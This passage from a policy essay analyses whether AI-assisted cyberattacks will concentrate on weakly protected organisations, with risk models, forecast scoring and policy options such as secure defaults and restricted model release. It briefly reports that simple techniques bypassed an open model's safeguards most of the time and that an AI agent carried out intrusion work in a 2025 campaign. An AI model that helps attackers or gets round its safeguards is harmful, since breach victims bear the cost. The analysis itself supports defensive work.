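| Weakly protected share of known-flaw victims after AI | 90%, as before AI | At 85%, no concentration | Dates of patch and break-in for each victim, and patching records of similar firms that escaped |
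| Uplift for pretexting | 1.5 | At 3.9, no concentration | Yearly number of breaches that begin with live deception |
| Uplift for zero-days | 2 | At 3.6, no concentration | Number of *breaches* before and after each patch |
| Weakly protected share of credential victims | 90% | At 60%, the share rises only from 76.1% to 76.5% | Whether the stolen account had multi-factor login, and how many other accounts did |
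| Breaches with no named route | Like the rest | If protection makes no difference and uplift is 5, the share falls from 74.5% to 71.5% | Fuller investigation of first steps |

The weakly protected share of victims on each route can be calculated from the kind of figures Verizon already publishes for small businesses. Exploited flaws began 26% of small businesses' breaches and 31% of breaches overall, so small businesses' share of exploitation victims is 26 ÷ 31, or 84%, of their share of all victims. For phishing, the figures are 9% and 16%, so their share of phishing victims is 56% of their share of all victims. If contributors recorded whether each victim had the basic measures in place before the breach, the same division would give measured shares of weakly protected victims instead of inferred ones.

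Uplift is harder to measure, because nobody can observe how many breaches there would have been without AI. But the victim share depends only on the *ratios* between uplifts. A general rise in cybercrime multiplies breaches through every route by the same factor, so it cancels out. Counts of breaches by route before and after the spread of agentic tools would therefore help a lot in estimating these ratios. The counts have to come from a stable set of contributors, since a change in who reports can look like a change in how attackers get in.

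The biggest gap is in data on failed attacks. Murray and colleagues point out that attackers typically reveal only their successes, victims can report only the attacks they detect, and data on the chance of success by type of both attacker and defender are rare. Those data would show directly whether AI raises the odds of a successful attack by a larger factor for well protected organisations than for the rest, which is only an assumption in the route formula.

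## Forecasting misuse by type of victim

A forecast of more AI-enabled attacks will almost certainly come true, but it doesn't indicate which types of organisation will be attacked. The forecast would be right if breaches doubled and became concentrated in fewer types of organisation, spread to more types, or grew in proportion across all of them.

Such a forecast is also hard to score, because investigators can rarely tell whether an attacker used AI. Official statements are a poor substitute for data. On 3 November 2026, Martin reported that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the surge in newly discovered flaws. Before the end of the month, the NCSC reported a marked rise in attacks since September. A forecast scored against such statements could have been judged right or wrong depending on the week.

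Forecasts are more useful when they treat each group of victims separately.

### A risk model for each kind of victim

Murray and colleagues, many of whom work at the AI risk organisation SaferAI, calculate the yearly harm from one type of attack as

attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success.

The example without AI is ransomware against small and medium-sized firms. Ten gangs each make 200 attempts a year, 6.4% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim about $0.8 million. That gives 128 successful attacks and roughly $102 million of harm a year. The 6.4% is the product of the attacker's chances of getting through each stage, from first access to encrypting the files. The $0.8 million consists of $650,000 for recovery and an average ransom of $165,000, assuming 30% of victims pay $550,000.

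In this formula, volume uplift is the growth in the number of gangs multiplied by the growth in attempts per gang, and efficacy uplift is the growth in the chance of success. If AI doubled both the number of gangs and the attempts each gang made, and raised the chance of success to 9.6%, volume uplift would be 4 and efficacy uplift would be 1.5. Harm would grow sixfold, to about $614 million.

Murray and colleagues have no equation for target uplift. One difficulty is that if nobody currently attempts a type of attack, such as sabotage of a uranium plant by amateurs, the starting number is zero, and multiplying zero can't show an increase. Forecasts of target uplift therefore work better as counts than as growth factors.

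The study compares pairs of scenarios with the same type of attacker and different targets. In the ransomware pair, the small firm has 75 to 250 employees and the large one has revenue of $250 million to $1 billion. The large firm also scores about one level higher on a standard scale of security maturity. The comparison therefore reflects differences in both size and protection, and can't separate their effects.

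### Small and large targets in the models

For ransomware, better AI increases the number of attackers who go after small firms but hardly changes the number who go after large ones. The number of successful attacks per attacker also rises much more against small firms. Murray and colleagues see no clear sign of target uplift here. If they are right, ransomware will become more concentrated on small, weakly protected firms.

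In the infrastructure scenarios, highly capable state-level attackers try to cut off electricity from either a small regional distributor with about 500,000 customers or a large utility serving 7 to 9 million. As AI improves, the number of attackers targeting large utilities grows relative to the number targeting small ones, but successful attacks grow less against the large utilities. A forecaster should ask about ransomware and infrastructure separately, since the answers may differ.

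The evidence behind these results is thin. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who took part estimated AI's effect only on ransomware against small firms. For the other eight scenarios, including ransomware against large firms, the researchers used simulated experts, and one real expert checked their answers for implausible values. Even for small firms, the simulated experts' estimates ranged from about $9 million to $1.7 billion of harm a year.

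The estimates also depend on two benchmarks and on the AI of October 2025, when the best scores used were 55% on Cybench's hacking puzzles and 12.5% on BountyBench's real software flaws. Models have since broken into a hardened test network without help. Neither benchmark tests deception, so the results provide little evidence about fraudulent phone calls. Such calls alone could make attacks spread across more types of victim instead of concentrating on fewer.

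The models hold defences fixed while attackers improve, so breaches could be more or less concentrated than the models imply, depending on who gets defensive AI first. The formula is more useful than the exact numbers because a forecaster using it must specify which of the four quantities will change, and for which victims.

### How NCSC's forecasts turned out

NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024, forecast AI's effects over the following two years by type of attacker. NCSC expected novices to gain most in deceiving people, from a low base, and nothing in moving around inside networks. In May 2025 it extended its forecasts to 2027, warning that "technical surprise is likely".

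The NCSC uses a fixed vocabulary for probability, in which "unlikely" means 25–35%, "highly likely" 80–90% and "almost certain" at least 95%. Readers can therefore score its forecasts if the predicted events are clear enough.

| Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| **2024:** the threat would come from improved versions of existing techniques | Came true, on Verizon's and Anthropic's evidence |
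| **2024:** AI would help attackers mainly with deception | Partly true: they used it for phishing, but phishing's share of breaches did not rise |
| **2024:** AI would help little with movement inside networks | Too low: in the 2025 spying campaign, an AI agent did much of this work |
| **2025:** the time from disclosure to exploitation would shrink further from days | Came true for some flaws, which attackers now exploit within hours |
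| **2025:** AI tools would spread to more attackers | Came true with Artex and similar frameworks |
| **2025:** fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely "to 2027" | Undecided |
| **2025:** a "digital divide" would open between systems | Too vague to score |

The forecast about full automation may still hold. People did 10% to 20% of the work in the 2025 spying campaign, and the models that later completed test attacks without human help faced no human defenders. But the NCSC didn't say whether "to 2027" includes 2027 itself. If it does, a probability of 25–35% now looks too low.

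NCSC's prediction of a digital divide comes closest to a forecast about victims. NCSC expected the divide because it saw only a remote chance that everyone would have AI for defence by 2027. The argument was sensible, but NCSC didn't define "keeping pace" or say how to measure the gap. If breach rates rose from 4.5% to 9% for weakly protected organisations and from 1.5% to 3% for the rest, the gap would double from 3 to 6 percentage points, but the relative risk would still be 3. Some people would call that a growing divide, but by the definitions used here it is proportional growth.

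NCSC's newest assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, and its 2026 annual review both contain forecasts to 2028. According to Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, NCSC considers it highly likely that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028. It also considers it highly likely that China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of the review, adds that attackers' speed, scale and efficiency will probably change much more than their goals.

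A single attack would make the ransomware forecast come true, so it can't be used to predict how the mix of victims will change. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports a more relevant forecast from NCSC, that by 2028 attackers will probably use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology "at scale". This suggests that victims will be concentrated among organisations that still use old systems, though these include many large and otherwise well protected ones. To score the forecast, someone would have to decide what counts as "at scale".

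NCSC also expects defenders to keep a "structural advantage" because they control the systems under attack, but Martin notes NCSC's warning that this "is not a given". The advantage could keep breaches from concentrating among weakly protected organisations only if those organisations had it too.

The annual review's figures aren't enough to answer the question. Between September 2025 and August 2026, NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks, of which 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant. These counts have no denominator, and more reports could simply mean that more victims came forward. The review does contain one useful figure on methods. Constantin reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began with attackers exploiting public-facing applications, phishing, misusing valid accounts or exploiting remote services, so these familiar methods evidently work against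 large organisations too.

### Danger thresholds and weakly protected victims

AI developers make a kind of forecast when they decide which abilities would make a model dangerous. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. In the April 2025 version, a model reached the "High" level for cybersecurity if it removed obstacles to attacking at scale, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws useful to attackers. Every part of the definition of the "Critical" level referred to hardened targets.

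The "High" level could cover some models that threaten only weakly protected organisations, because its second example doesn't mention defences. But a model that only helps criminals guess passwords and reuse old exploits might not qualify. The FortiGate attacker's AI tools failed against patched software, yet the attacker still got into more than 600 firewalls. In AISI's tests, a hardened network was defeated about eight months after the first complete attack on a weakly defended one. If a threshold were tied to hardened targets, models could be useful against less protected organisations for about that long before any model reached it.

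OpenAI sets a high threshold because its framework is meant to prevent severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The small-firm ransomware scenario, at $102 million a year, is about a thousand times too small to qualify. But Murray and colleagues cite estimates that all cybercrime already costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year. If AI doubled that, the extra damage would count as severe even if no hardened targets were breached. Thresholds that focus on hardened targets can therefore miss large harm made up of many small losses.

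Criminals might use another company's model anyway, and most Artex users seem to rely on cheap open ones. That is a good reason to estimate how much harm a particular model adds, but not to leave weakly protected victims out of the estimate. Developers can write a threshold that covers these victims. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, had one for models that could fully automate opportunistic attacks on organisations with limited security.

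Murray and colleagues object more broadly to the "if-then" rules in most developers' frameworks, under which a certain test result triggers certain safeguards. Such rules don't measure risk, so nobody can tell how much the safeguards reduce it. Murray and colleagues would rather set limits on expected harm. A developer could estimate that harm separately for weakly and well protected organisations, and count victims as well as dollars so that the total reflects harm to small firms.

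### Writing forecasts that can be scored

A forecaster can avoid most of these problems by settling the details in advance:

1. **Define the groups.** For example, a British business is weakly protected if it has acted on fewer than five of the ten areas in the government's security guidance. The definition has to stay the same even if official standards become stricter.
2. **Ask separately about victims, routes and losses.** Weakly protected organisations' share of victims can rise while their share of losses falls.
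3. **Find a source with a suitable denominator.** For victims, this means the number of organisations of each kind, including those without a breach. For routes it means all breaches with a known beginning, and for average losses, all paid claims.
4. **Decide what to do if the source changes.** A forecaster who had predicted at least 15% for credential abuse in Verizon's 2026 report would have been wrong only because of the new pretexting category.
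5. **List the early signs of each outcome, and set a date for scoring.**

The table gives a question of each kind.

| Subject | Question | Source | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims | Will the breach rate grow by a larger factor among weakly protected organisations between 2025 and 2027? | An insurer's claims per 100 policies, split by protection | Relative risk of about 3 |
| Routes | Will exploited flaws begin more than 31% of breaches? | Verizon's 2027 edition | 31% |
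| Losses | Will large American firms' average claim be more than 31 times that of small ones in 2026? | Chubb's next claims report | $4.4 million against $142,000, a ratio of 31 |

The period matters for the route question, for example, because a large change in the autumn would barely affect the annual figure. Verizon's next edition should cover a full year, but attacks with agentic tools rose only in the last two months of that year. If the middle uplifts from the earlier calculation applied only to those months, just over 32% of the year's breaches would begin with an exploited flaw.

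Some signs would appear long before the annual statistics. Breaches would be more likely to concentrate among poorly defended organisations if attackers' leaked logs showed that they repeatedly gave up on hardened networks, or if most victims of a new flaw had left it unpatched for months after a fix was available. Signs that breaches were spreading to better-defended organisations would include a reliable exploit that spreads within hours of a patch's release, or AI that can persuade help desks to reset accounts.

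Another useful indicator is the British government's figure that organisations with the Cyber Essentials controls make 92% fewer insurance claims. If the next comparable figure were 80%, the implied relative risk of a claim without the controls would fall from about 12 to 5, which would be a strong sign of broadening. Proportional growth is the hardest outcome to spot early, because its main sign is that claims rise everywhere while such ratios stay the same.

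### One question worked through

The question about victims is about breach rates because the share of victims can mislead when organisations improve their security. If weakly protected organisations fell from 60% to 50% of all organisations but remained three times as likely to be breached as the rest, their share of victims would fall from 82% to 75%. That would look like broadening, even though the relative risk had not changed.

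Only 3% of the 2,112 businesses in the UK survey, or about 63, suffered cybercrime other than phishing. If weakly protected businesses were three times as likely to be victims as well-protected ones, about 52 of the 63 would be weakly protected and 11 well protected. An insurer of Coalition's size, with 100,000 policyholders and 1.54 claims per 100 policies, would have a much larger sample, with about 1,260 claims from weakly protected clients and 280 from the rest.

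The number of victims matters because the expected difference is small. In the middle case of the earlier calculation, breaches grow 2.4-fold among weakly protected organisations and 2.1-fold among the others. If that case is right, random variation would still make the survey give the wrong answer about 36% of the time, while the insurer's data would do so about 3% of the time. The survey would be only slightly better than tossing a coin. (Both figures assume that breaches are independent, so an attack on one supplier that led to hundreds of claims would make the insurer's data less reliable.)

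Insurers' public reports usually split claims by the victim's size, not by how well protected it was. Marsh McLennan's comparison of questionnaires with claims shows that the necessary data exist, but a forecaster would need someone to agree in advance to publish them. The insurer should classify clients by their questionnaire answers at the start of each year, before any claims, and count the claims received by the following 31 March. The forecast could be scored on 30 June 2028, and the question would be void if no figures had been published by then.

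The three patterns of uplift from the earlier calculation provide a starting probability. The chances in the third column are assumptions.

| Uplift | Growth among weakly protected ÷ growth among well protected | Chance of this pattern | Chance that the data show "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.13 | 25% | 91% |
| Middle | 1.16 | 45% | 97% |
| High | 0.85 | 30% | 1% |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the results gives 67%. This is probably a little too high, because well protected organisations may become a larger share of victims within each entry route, and the calculation leaves out such shifts. A forecast of 60% allows for them.

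The forecaster can also decide beforehand how to react to news. Suppose a freely available model defeats a hardened test network in early 2027, and the forecaster raises the chance of the high-uplift pattern from 30% to 50% and lowers the other two proportionally. The calculated probability of "yes" then falls from 67% to 48%, before allowing for any changes within routes.

A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the result, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Lower scores are better. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the answer is yes and 0.36 if it is no, while 50% scores 0.25 either way. One result is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, so it would be better to ask the same question for several insurers, countries and years.

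## Choosing policies under each possible shift

With concentration forecast at 60%, a government that plans for it has a 40% chance of being wrong. How much that would matter depends on the policy. In the earlier example of 1,000 organisations, half of them weakly protected, AI raised the number of breaches from 50 to 100 a year. The table shows how many of those 100 breaches three invented policies would prevent.

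| Policy | Concentration | Proportional growth | Broadening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make 100 weakly protected organisations well protected | 16 | 12 | 8 |
| Halve the breach rate of 100 well protected organisations with extra defences | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Make common products safer, preventing 15% of breaches everywhere | 15 | 15 | 15 |

The first row comes from the gap between the two groups' breach rates. Under concentration the rates are 18% and 2%, so moving 100 organisations from the higher-rate group to the lower-rate group prevents 16 breaches. Before AI, the same move would have prevented 6. Basic security becomes more valuable under all three outcomes, even broadening.

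Helping the weakly protected also prevents more breaches than extra defences for the well protected in every column, but if protection causes only half of the gap in breach rates, the first row falls to 8, 6 and 4. In the earlier calculation at 2025 prices, a breach also cost a well protected victim 2.5 times as much as a weakly protected one. With both adjustments, the extra defences would save more money under broadening (3 × 2.5 = 7.5, against 4). Which outcome occurs therefore matters more to a government that wants to reduce total losses than to one that wants to reduce the number of victims.

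### When protection only diverts an attack

Those figures assume that an attacker who fails to breach one firm won't breach another instead. Critics of security standards often say that attackers will move to the next weakest target. Whether they do depends on how many targets they were already attacking.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 firms are weakly protected, and a gang can tell which. An attempt succeeds 10% of the time against a weakly protected firm and 1% against a well protected one. The gang tries each firm at most once a year.

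| Weakly protected firms that improve | Breaches if the gang can make 100 attempts | Breaches if it can make 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 28 |
| 50 | 10 | 23.5 |
| 150 | 5.5 | 14.5 |

With 100 attempts, the gang has twice as many easy targets as it can attack. If 50 firms improve, it attacks others instead and still breaches 10. The number of breaches falls only when fewer than 100 easy targets remain. With 1,000 attempts, the gang already attacks everyone, so every firm that improves lowers the expected number of breaches.

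AI that reduces the effort each attempt takes therefore weakens the objection about diversion. Diversion remains a problem where something else limits the gang, such as the number of ransoms it can negotiate and launder. For example, a gang that can handle ten victims a year will respond to failed attempts by trying other organisations until it has ten.

Diversion also requires attackers to see which firms are protected. If the gang with 100 attempts chose firms at random, it would breach 2.8 firms on average, falling to 2.35 after 50 firms improved. Compared with protection that an attacker discovers only by failing, visible protection, such as a published certificate, is better for the firm that has it but worse for its neighbours.

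Protecting one firm can prevent breaches elsewhere. A patched computer can't pass on a worm like WannaCry, and Murphy and Stone point out that thieves can use passwords leaked by one company to get into accounts at others.

### Help for the weakly protected

Britain's main minimum standard, Cyber Essentials, is voluntary for most businesses, and only 5% hold the certificate. DSIT's *DCMS cyber security newsletter* (2026) reports that the scheme is still growing and that ministers have invited businesses to sign a Cyber Resilience Pledge. Growth doesn't show whether the scheme works, however. The closest evidence is the figure of 92% fewer insurance claims, which probably partly reflects the kind of organisation that chooses to adopt the controls. After NCSC's 2025 review, Joseph Jarnecki of the think tank RUSI doubted that Britain's strategy was working fast enough.

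Making the standard compulsory would reach more of the neglectful firms, but it would also burden small ones. During the debates on Britain's new cyber security bill, an MP asked for reporting obligations to be "as minimal as possible", according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Debate*.

A rough calculation shows how much of a burden is reasonable. Before AI, a weakly protected organisation had perhaps a 4.5% yearly chance of a breach and a well protected one 1.5%. If a breach costs a small firm $142,000, the average claim among Chubb's small clients, good protection saves it an average of 3% of that, or about $4,300 a year. In the middle case of the earlier model, the gap in breach rates grows to 7.65 percentage points and the saving to about $11,000. Both savings estimates are probably too high, because protection may not cause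 the whole gap and many breaches cost less than an insured claim. Even a quarter of the saving would justify multi-factor login and automatic updates at most small firms. It might not justify a long audit, and filing reports doesn't protect the firm itself.

Governments can also do some of the work themselves. NCSC's free Early Warning service alerted 8,500 organisations to a suspected compromise in the year to August 2026, as Constantin reports. Nobody has published how many of them stopped the attack in time. Scanning for exposed systems could help before a compromise happens. A government could have found the FortiGate victims' open management pages before the attacker did and told the owners.

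A warning is of little use to a firm with nobody to act on it. Murphy and Stone therefore recommend that governments subsidise security audits and services for small firms, or provide them directly. Several firms could also share one specialist. Money is a constraint. The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) describes a £90 million government package for the country's digital defences, which would be about £64 for each of Britain's roughly 1.4 million businesses. Murphy and Stone also warn that many firms would compete for the same scarce specialists after a wave of attacks, so the help is worth more if it comes early.

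Insurers can require multi-factor login or prompt patching before they sell a policy. This costs the government nothing, and insurers have their own reasons to check. But it doesn't reach firms that go without insurance, which probably include many of those with the weakest security.

### Making neglect more expensive

Murphy and Stone's other main proposal is to let people sue a company that loses their data in an attack after failing to take reasonable precautions. The law would define what counts as negligent, and the government could raise that standard over time. The aim is to make companies pay for harm that now falls on their customers. Equifax paid at least $380 million to compensate users, or only about $2.60 for each person whose records the attackers took.

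A right to sue would put pressure on companies like Equifax, which employ lawyers to watch for legal risk. Murphy and Stone accept that it may not change how small firms behave, since they might not know about the risk. It would therefore do least to protect many of the firms they expect attackers to target next. It would also do little under broadening, because a company that met the legal standard would not be liable for a breach.

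Their advice to companies is cheaper to follow:

- Give one senior person the authority to order security changes.
- Check suppliers' security records before buying.
- Measure how long patches take to reach every machine.
- Use AI tools to review code.
- Keep a complete inventory of systems.

None of the five steps requires a forecast of who the victims will be.

### Duties on software makers and suppliers

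When NCSC published its annual review in November 2026, Richard Horne said, as quoted by Constantin, "For decades we have collectively got away with tech on the cheap." NCSC says in *Cyber chief* (2026) that this has left British organisations exposed, and calls for urgent investment in resilience.

Such criticism is partly unfair to the victims and too lenient on the companies that sold them insecure products. PHP's maintainers knew about worrying bugs for two years before they fixed them, so customers had no patch to install during that time. The FortiGate victims did neglect their firewalls, but all of them would have been protected if the firewalls had, by default, blocked internet access to the management page without multi-factor login. Changing one default setting is easier than persuading more than 600 owners to change it themselves.

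The EU's Cyber Resilience Act puts such duties on manufacturers. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and a full notification within 72 hours. They must also file a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available (Bassill, 2026). As adopted in 2024, the Act delays most of its other requirements, including secure default settings, until December 2027. It is too early to measure any effect, and the duties now in force make manufacturers report flaws rather than prevent them.

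Manufacturers also need to deliver fixes faster. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, gave a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. Prompt patching could not have protected users, because they had no update to install. A manufacturer could close this gap by publishing the code for a fix only when the update is ready.

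Such duties suit companies better than volunteers. Murphy and Stone note that a few unpaid or underfunded developers often maintain software that millions of systems use. Fining them would achieve little. Murphy and Stone also recommend public money for tools that find and fix flaws, which would help more and benefit every user who installs the fixes.

Rules for service providers can protect customers from attacks that their own patching could not prevent, such as the one on ConnectWise. The EU's NIS2 directive requires medium-sized and large organisations in important sectors, including IT service providers, to manage their cyber risks and report serious incidents. Member states have to write it into national law, and some have been slow. The Dutch law took effect on 15 August 2026, almost two years after the EU's deadline, with no general grace period, according to Clyde & Co's *Dutch Cybersecurity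 Act enters into force on 15 August 2026* (2026).

Britain's equivalent, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, is not yet law. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the bill will return to the Lords on 7 December (Business Quarter, *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges*, 2026). The bill would require providers to report a serious incident within 24 hours, send details within 72 hours and tell affected customers. It would also extend existing regulation to data centres, critical suppliers and managed service providers, which run other organisations' IT (Shelby, *The UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, 2026).

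The bill covers only large and medium-sized managed service providers. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, justified including them on the grounds that they have "widespread and trusted access to clients", according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting)*. Small providers often have the same kind of access, and many small firms probably rely on them. A House of Lords committee has urged ministers to widen the scope of regulation and give regulators enough resources to enforce it, according to Martin's *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (2026).

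The bill's other weakness is timing. The government plans to phase in the duties after consulting on details, according to MLex's *UK implementation plans for cyber bill include phased new duties* (2026), and ComplianceHub (2026), a compliance website, expects little practical effect before about 2028. A late amendment, dated 19 October, could be useful sooner to anyone studying who the victims are. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as meant to help the government learn how AI-related incidents happen. If reports made under the amendment also recorded each victim's defences, they would supply some of the data that the published case reports lack.

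### Restrictions on the strongest models

Governments and developers can also try to keep dangerous abilities away from attackers. Anthropic, for example, gave Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, through Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a post by Anthropic researchers, reports that those defenders used the model to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software.

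The head start lasted about five months. By September, Z.ai had released GLM-5.3, which can also build complete exploits by itself. It is an open model, so anyone can download and run it. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but an American government assessment also found GLM-5.3 the most capable open model for cyber work.

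Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones differ slightly. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months for GLM-5.2, down from a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025. In October, Lee and Barry's (2026) *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated that a later version, GLM-5.3, performed as well on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The two estimates use different models and tests, so they don't show that the lag has started to grow again.

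**Against weak targets,** a six-month lag in downloadable models hardly matters. The FortiGate attacker broke into hundreds of networks with the commercial models of January 2026. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well in simulated network attacks as Claude Opus 4.5, one of the leading models when that campaign began. An attacker could now run a similar campaign more cheaply on a downloaded model. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model but a less capable one.

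**Against zero-days,** the same six months can be very valuable if defenders use them quickly. Suppose a defender's model finds a flaw on the first day, the software maker takes 90 days to fix it, and the slowest customers take another 90 days to install the patch. Everyone is patched after 180 days, just before a comparable open model appears. If the defender finds the flaw two months later, the slowest customers are still exposed for a month or two after the open model arrives. A customer that patches within a week is protected in both cases.

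Restricted release therefore turns some zero-days into known flaws before most attackers can find them. That works against broadening, but it does little for organisations that patch slowly unless someone also helps them patch.

Early access to advanced models is most useful to software makers and large service providers, because their fixes reach many customers. The European Commission is planning rules for "structured access" to these models for cyber security, along with a platform where organisations in critical sectors can test AI tools, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*. Giving access only to critical organisations would protect their networks, but everyone else would miss much of the benefit.

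Monitoring accounts has a narrower use. Anthropic's bans on 832 accounts interrupted some attackers and produced much of the evidence on how criminals use AI. But a banned user can switch to an open model, which nobody can monitor in the same way. AISI points out that safeguards trained into open models are often easy to remove. Monitoring therefore helps most against attackers who need the strongest models, such as those searching for zero-days in well-defended software.

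### The policies side by side

The ratings below are judgements about how many breaches each policy could prevent in each outcome, assuming that broadening comes mainly from zero-days, faster exploits and attacks through suppliers. If it comes mainly from deceptive phone calls instead, stricter help-desk checks would prevent more breaches than any policy in the table.

| Policy | Concentration | Proportional growth | Broadening | Position in December 2026 |
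|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum standards, with paid help for small firms | High | High | Medium | Cyber Essentials is voluntary for most |
| Free scanning and warnings | High | High | Medium | Early Warning is running; effect unmeasured |
| Insurance conditions | Medium | Medium | Low | Set by insurers |
| Right to sue after a data breach | Medium | Medium | Low | Exists in some places, such as California |
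| Secure defaults and faster fixes | High | High | High | EU reporting duties apply; most others due in December 2027 |
| Duties on service providers | Medium | High | High | NIS2 applies in the Netherlands; UK bill not yet law |
| Restricted release with early access | Low | Medium | High, for some months | Up to developers in most cases |
| Monitoring of AI accounts | Low | Low | Medium | Closed models only |
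| Network monitoring and segmentation | Low | Medium | High | Mostly voluntary |

Secure defaults and faster fixes are the best choice for a government that doesn't know which outcome it faces, because they protect careless and careful customers alike. Duties on service providers are nearly as good. Basic security for weakly protected organisations is also a good choice, since they have the higher breach rate even under broadening.

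The laws on makers and providers will take a year or more to have much effect, while open models may match today's best closed ones by the summer of 2027. Scanning, warnings and subsidised help can start now, so they deserve funding first, even though better products would eventually make some of that help unnecessary.

Organisations can hedge in the same way without waiting for a law. New Zealand's NCSC, in *Frontier AI* (2026), advises them to meet minimum standards and expose fewer systems to the internet. It also advises them to assume that an attacker will get in, watch for unusual behaviour and prepare a response. The first two measures make a firm a harder target for the low-effort attacks that are already common, and the rest limit the damage if a better-equipped attacker gets past them.
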